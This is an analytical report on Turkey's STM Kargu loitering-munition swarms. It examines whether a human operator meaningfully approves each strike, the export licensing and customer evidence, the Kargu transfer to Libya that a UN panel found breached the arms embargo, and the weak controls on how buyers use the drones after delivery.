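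The published descriptions best support the view that the operator gave one command for the whole attack. Army Recognition's *STM Executes Türkiye’s First Live-Fire Drone Swarm Using 20 KARGU Loitering Munitions* describes the January test in much the same way, with one operator authorising the strike while the swarm handles the routes and divides up the targets. However, this analysis relies on STM's account, which does not say what the operator had seen before giving the command. It is therefore unclear whether the operator selected the targets by checking all three on the tablet, or approved only an area and left the selection to software.

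Watching the exercise would also not show whether the swarm attacks only approved figures, because a swarm that attacks every human figure can look the same. A more informative test would put dummy civilians among the dummy soldiers, but STM has not reported doing this.

### Twelve seconds for twenty drones

If twenty Kargus dive together from 500 m at full speed, the dive takes 12 seconds. An operator checking each drone's target in that time, and cancelling any mistakes, would have 0.6 seconds per drone. That might be long enough to recognise a person, but not to work out whether he is carrying a rifle or a spade. The Kargu at the Winter-2023 exercise attacked from 150 m, which TurDef described as the most suitable altitude. From there the dive takes 3.6 seconds, leaving 0.18 seconds per drone, which is less than most people need to press a button when a light comes on.

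The operator might be able to cancel the entire attack with one command, although STM does not describe such a function. This would help if, for example, friendly troops entered the area. It would help less if one drone were heading for the wrong person, because the operator would first have to spot the mistake among twenty video feeds, and the software is designed so that nobody has to watch them all.

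But an operator can approve the targets before the attack. We say that artillery officers choose their targets even though they don't inspect each shell in flight. At 10 seconds per target, an operator would need 200 seconds to approve twenty targets, or 30 seconds to approve three, as in January. A Kargu has time for this even at its full range of 10 km, where it can search for over 21 minutes if it isn't coming back.

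The targets may move while the operator is still approving others. By the time they approve the twentieth target, the first approval is 190 seconds old. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 266 m, and a lorry at 40 km/h covers about 2.1 km. The delay hardly matters for a gun emplacement, but if the targets are soldiers on foot, the drones have to follow each approved person for more than three minutes without confusing them with anyone else.

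Approving people as a group is quicker, but leaves more to the software. An operator might spend 10 seconds looking at a group of soldiers and then send ten drones to attack it. The software would assign each drone a target. If a medic or a farmer walked up to the group after the approval, a drone might attack someone the operator had never seen.

One person cannot steer twenty simultaneous dives, so the product page's claim that the operator "fully" performs the strike cannot be literally true of a swarm. It could be true in a weaker sense if a person approves every target and the swarm attacks nothing else. STM advertises "dynamic mission updates" and target prioritisation, but doesn't say whether the swarm can add or switch targets after the command without new approval.

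Larger swarms would make individual approval harder. If each approval took 10 seconds, 60 targets would take 10 minutes, and the first approval would be almost 10 minutes old when the attack began. STM's *Geleceğin Harp Sahasında Türk İmzası* (2026) describes plans for swarms that combine air, land, sea and underwater drones and redistribute tasks during a mission. The company promised a common command-and-control system for them but did not say how many targets one operator would have to approve.

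## Exports and what Turkey controls after a sale

STM already had customers abroad when it showed its swarm to foreign military personnel at EFES. In June 2025 it said it had exported the Kargu to more than ten countries on three continents by 2024. Its export announcements do not name any of the countries.

### Who promotes a sale and who licenses it

The SSB buys the Kargu, owns most of STM and promotes the drone abroad. When STM (2021) announced the drone's first export contract, İsmail Demir, then head of the SSB, called it "a new achievement for us". The agency also gives STM new work, including a deal for the TIRPAN, a munition for attacking drone operators, signed at a Turkish arms fair described in TurDef's *SAHA EXPO 2026* (2026). According to SWP (2024), a German foreign policy institute, the SSB reports directly to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

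The Ministry of National Defence issues the export licence. Turkey described its procedure to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in *Turkey's Policy, Practices and Procedures for the Export of Conventional Arms* (2018). A company may open talks with a foreign buyer without permission, but it needs written approval for an export contract. It sends the ministry the contract, the quantity, the price and an end-user certificate, a document in which the buyer's authorities confirm who will receive the weapon. The ministry then decides case by case, taking into account UN embargoes and the possible effect on regional stability. Turkey issued 959 licences in 2017. Companies can ask the ministry or the SSB, which is STM's majority shareholder, whether a sale is likely to get a licence.

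Accounts of the Foreign Ministry's role differ. SWP writes that the foreign and defence ministries both issue licences. According to an older legal summary on Mondaq, the defence ministry issues the permit after the General Staff and the Foreign Ministry agree. TurDef reported on a bill that would make the Foreign Ministry's opinion the first step and its consent a condition. But the defence ministry's annual list of controlled goods, *2023 Yılı Kontrole Tabi Malzeme Listesi* (2022), still gives that ministry responsibility for export permits. Most likely, the Foreign Ministry can block a sale and the defence ministry signs the licence.

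### Export totals and the share of drones

Turkey exported $9.3 billion of defence and aerospace goods between January and November 2026, 25% more than in the same months of 2025. Haluk Görgün, the current head of the SSB, gave that figure in Anadolu Ajansı's *Savunma ve havacılık ihracatı 11 ayda 9,3 milyar dolara ulaştı*, along with a total of $11.85 billion for the latest twelve months. Exports rose from $2.28 billion in 2020 to $10.02 billion in 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish defense and aerospace exports maintain uninterrupted growth* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Turkey’s arms revenues hit record $14.5B as growth tops Israel, UAE* (2026) gives a higher figure, but it is the 2025 arms revenue of five Turkish companies, which would normally include domestic sales.

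Görgün did not give a separate figure for drones, but Baykar's exports offer a rough minimum. Baykar makes the Bayraktar TB2 and the Akıncı, armed drones much larger than the Kargu-2, and reported exports of $2.2 billion for 2025 in Anadolu Ajansı's *Baykar*. That is about 22% of the national total, and the drone share is probably higher because STM and other Turkish companies export drones too. Even if Baykar had exported nothing in 2020, its 2025 exports would account for only 28% of the growth in the national total since then, though The Jerusalem Post's *Turkish defense exports triple to $10 billion fueled by drone sales* credits drones with the boom.

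The Kargu is much smaller than the Akıncı, which can take off at about six tonnes, the weight of 780 Kargus, and, unlike the Kargu, returns after a strike. STM's export announcements give neither prices nor quantities, so outsiders cannot use them to calculate the Kargu's share of the total.

### Kargu customers, by strength of evidence

| Customer | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | July 2021 | STM announced a signed contract, the Kargu's first export |
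| Existing foreign user | May 2025 | STM announced a signed contract, the first for the armour-piercing version |
| A second existing foreign user | June 2025 | STM announced a signed contract for the armour-piercing version |
| Unnamed NATO and EU member | January 2026 | STM announced a signed contract, the first in Europe |
| Azerbaijan | June 2024 | Official video of a Kargu at an exercise there |
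| Peru | Not stated | Report of a purchase by a local company |
| Japan | September 2023 | STM's general manager said Japan had enquired |

The European contract covers both the Kargu and the Alpagu. STM said in *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026) that it would mount them on armoured vehicles and connect them to the customer's battle management software. Yaylali reported in *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* that STM had confirmed the deal to the defence publisher Janes. Both accounts rely on STM's statements, as the customer has not been identified and so cannot be asked to confirm them.

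The two armour-piercing contracts added no countries to the list of users. STM said in May 2025 that the first customer already used the anti-personnel version, and said the same of the second a month later. These two contracts and the 2021 contract account for at most three of the "more than 10" countries, so at least eight others appear only in STM's total.

That total has also become harder to interpret. In January 2026 STM said its drones as a whole were "in service" in 15 countries on four continents, although it had only just signed the European contract that added the fourth. By September, Savunma Günlüğü's *STM, Millî Savunma Teknolojileriyle Üç Kıtada Gücünü Sergiliyor* (2026) reported more than 15 countries for the Kargu alone. It is more likely that someone applied the figure for the whole range to its best-known product than that STM found several new customers in eight months,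 so "more than ten" is the safer number for the Kargu.

Azerbaijan is the most plausible of the named customers. Yaylali's article includes a still from an Azerbaijani defence ministry video of June 2024 that shows a soldier operating a Kargu during the exercise Caucasian Eagle. The soldier may be Turkish, since the caption gives no nationality and Turkish special forces also take part in the exercise. Turkish media had reported Kargus in Azerbaijan as early as autumn 2020, during the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. If those reports were right, the drones arrived before STM had signed any export contract for them, so they probably came from Turkish military stocks. Binnie photographed a Kargu on display at an arms fair in Baku in September 2024 (*ADEX 2024*), but companies also exhibit weapons in countries that have not bought them.

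The evidence for Peru is weaker. A private company, Diseños Casanave International, reportedly procured both anti-personnel and armour-piercing systems, but the claim includes no quantity or date. The company could also have been acting as an agent, or buying a few drones to demonstrate to the armed forces.

Japan has shown interest in the Kargu, according to Army Recognition's *Japan eyes Türkiye STM's Kargu kamikaze drones* (2023), which cites an interview with Özgür Güleryüz. This is weak evidence of a likely purchase, because a defence ministry can enquire with almost no commitment and a seller benefits from publicising the enquiry.

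### The transfer to Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya found that Turkey had transferred the Kargu-2 there in breach of the UN arms embargo, so Libya does not belong in a list of sales. The Panel says it identified the transfer on 27 May 2020. The transfer finding is separate from the Panel's two paragraphs on autonomous attacks and easier to establish, because wreckage or a photograph is enough to show that a Kargu-2 was in Libya.

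STM signed its first export contract nearly 14 months after that date, so the drones in Libya probably came from the Turkish state rather than through an ordinary commercial sale. The licensing procedure may therefore never have applied to them. Turkey had signed a military cooperation agreement with Serraj's government in November 2019, but such an agreement does not lift a Security Council embargo.

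In its 2018 statement to the OSCE, Turkey said it "fully adheres" to UN arms embargoes. The Panel called the embargo on Libya "totally ineffective" and violations by the states directly supporting the warring sides "extensive, blatant and with complete disregard for the sanctions measures". It added that these states controlled the whole supply chain, which made violations harder to detect. An end-user certificate is of little use when the government that is supposed to check it is also sending the weapons.

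### Human control after delivery

STM has promised human control in its sales announcements since the first contract. In July 2021 it wrote that operators had complete control of each mission, "limiting the platform's autonomy to navigational purposes only". In January 2026 it said that the Kargu and the Alpagu operate entirely under operator control "for target detection and engagement". The second promise is hard to reconcile with the swarms mentioned in the same announcement, because drones in those swarms detect targets themselves. STM did not say whether the European customer is getting the swarm software.

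Both promises describe the product that STM sells, but the buyer's army decides how to use it. In its export announcements, STM does not say whether a customer can switch modes, install its own software or alter STM's, and it does not mention a technical lock. One kind of lock would let the drone run only software with STM's digital signature, though a determined buyer could bypass it by replacing the flight computer. A fuze that armed only after a coded command from the operator's tablet would be harder to bypass and more dangerous to experiment with, but it would not prove that anyone had looked at the target.

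STM's sales statements suggest that it adapts its products to the buyer. In 2021 Güleryüz said the company attached great importance to "knowledge transfer", and in 2026 he promised the European customer "full operational alignment" with its existing platforms and doctrines. Doctrine can include who approves a strike and how. Alignment may only mean that the drone's position appears on the vehicle's map, and STM has not said that it would remove the operator for any customer. But once the controls move from STM's tablet to a vehicle's combat system, software made for that customer partly determines what the operator sees and has to approve.

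A sales contract could require that a person order every strike, but STM does not mention any restriction on use in its announcements. The defence ministry's export permit form, the *İhracat İzin Belgesi*, has fields for the reason for the export, the country, the recipient, the period and the items, but not for how the recipient may use them. End-user certificates mainly cover who holds a weapon. A rule on human control would have to be in the sales contract or in a condition that officials add to the certificate or the licence.

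Any restriction on autonomous attacks would have to be enforced after the sale. The OSCE questionnaire asked about checks on end-user certificates before and after delivery. Turkey replied that it judges the certificates' reliability by the buying country's past record, and did not describe any inspection after delivery. Ethiopanorama (2024) published written questions from Oğuz Kaan Salıcı, an opposition member of parliament, who asked how the government detects buyers passing weapons on to third parties and what penalties those buyers face. A switch to autonomous attacks could be harder to detect than these transfers, which leave a physical trail, because it might leave no trace outside the drone's software.

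Turkey can revoke an export licence, but this does not disable drones that have already arrived. The Treasury also has to compensate the exporter, which gives the government a financial reason to hesitate. In 2018 the decision to revoke belonged to the Council of Ministers. The council's powers have since passed to the president, to whom the SSB reports, so the decision is presumably now his.

Turkey has some leverage after a sale because the Kargu is ammunition. A customer that fires a hundred of them has to order more, and each new order needs a licence. In a long war, Turkey could refuse that licence if it learned of misuse and was willing to give up the sale. Refusing would not stop the customer from using the drones it already had. STM's promise is therefore weak evidence of how customers will use the Kargu, though it is reasonable evidence of how the company intends them to use it.

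An international agreement could set the same limits for every buyer and seller. In November 2023 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, and Turkey was one of eight states that abstained. The resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and did not restrict any weapon. Turkey therefore withheld its support from a fairly mild step, though its abstention does not show that it opposes all limits.

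### The Kargu FPV, now called ALKAN

STM has renamed its Kargu FPV drone the STM ALKAN, and Turkish security forces have received the first ones, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Milli kamikaze FPV "STM ALKAN" Türk güvenlik güçlerinin envanterine girdi* of November 2026. The operator of an FPV ("first-person view") drone flies it using live video from its camera. The ALKAN has the same 10 km range as the Kargu but a top speed of 140 km/h, and the operator can control it through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect.

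The two drones are easy to confuse because they share warheads, fuzes and a former name. A report of a "Kargu" sale or strike from before the name change could refer to either drone, and a Kargu warhead found in wreckage is no longer enough to identify the drone that carried it.

STM describes the roles of the operator and the software much more clearly for the ALKAN. The operator marks the target, and image-processing software then steers the dive. Anadolu's article describes this under a subheading containing the phrase "autonomous and precise hit" ("otonom ve hassas vuruş"), which STM used for the Kargu in 2018. Here the phrase clearly means terminal guidance onto a target that a person has chosen. That makes it somewhat more likely that it meant the same in 2018, although the article appeared eight years later and concerns a different drone.
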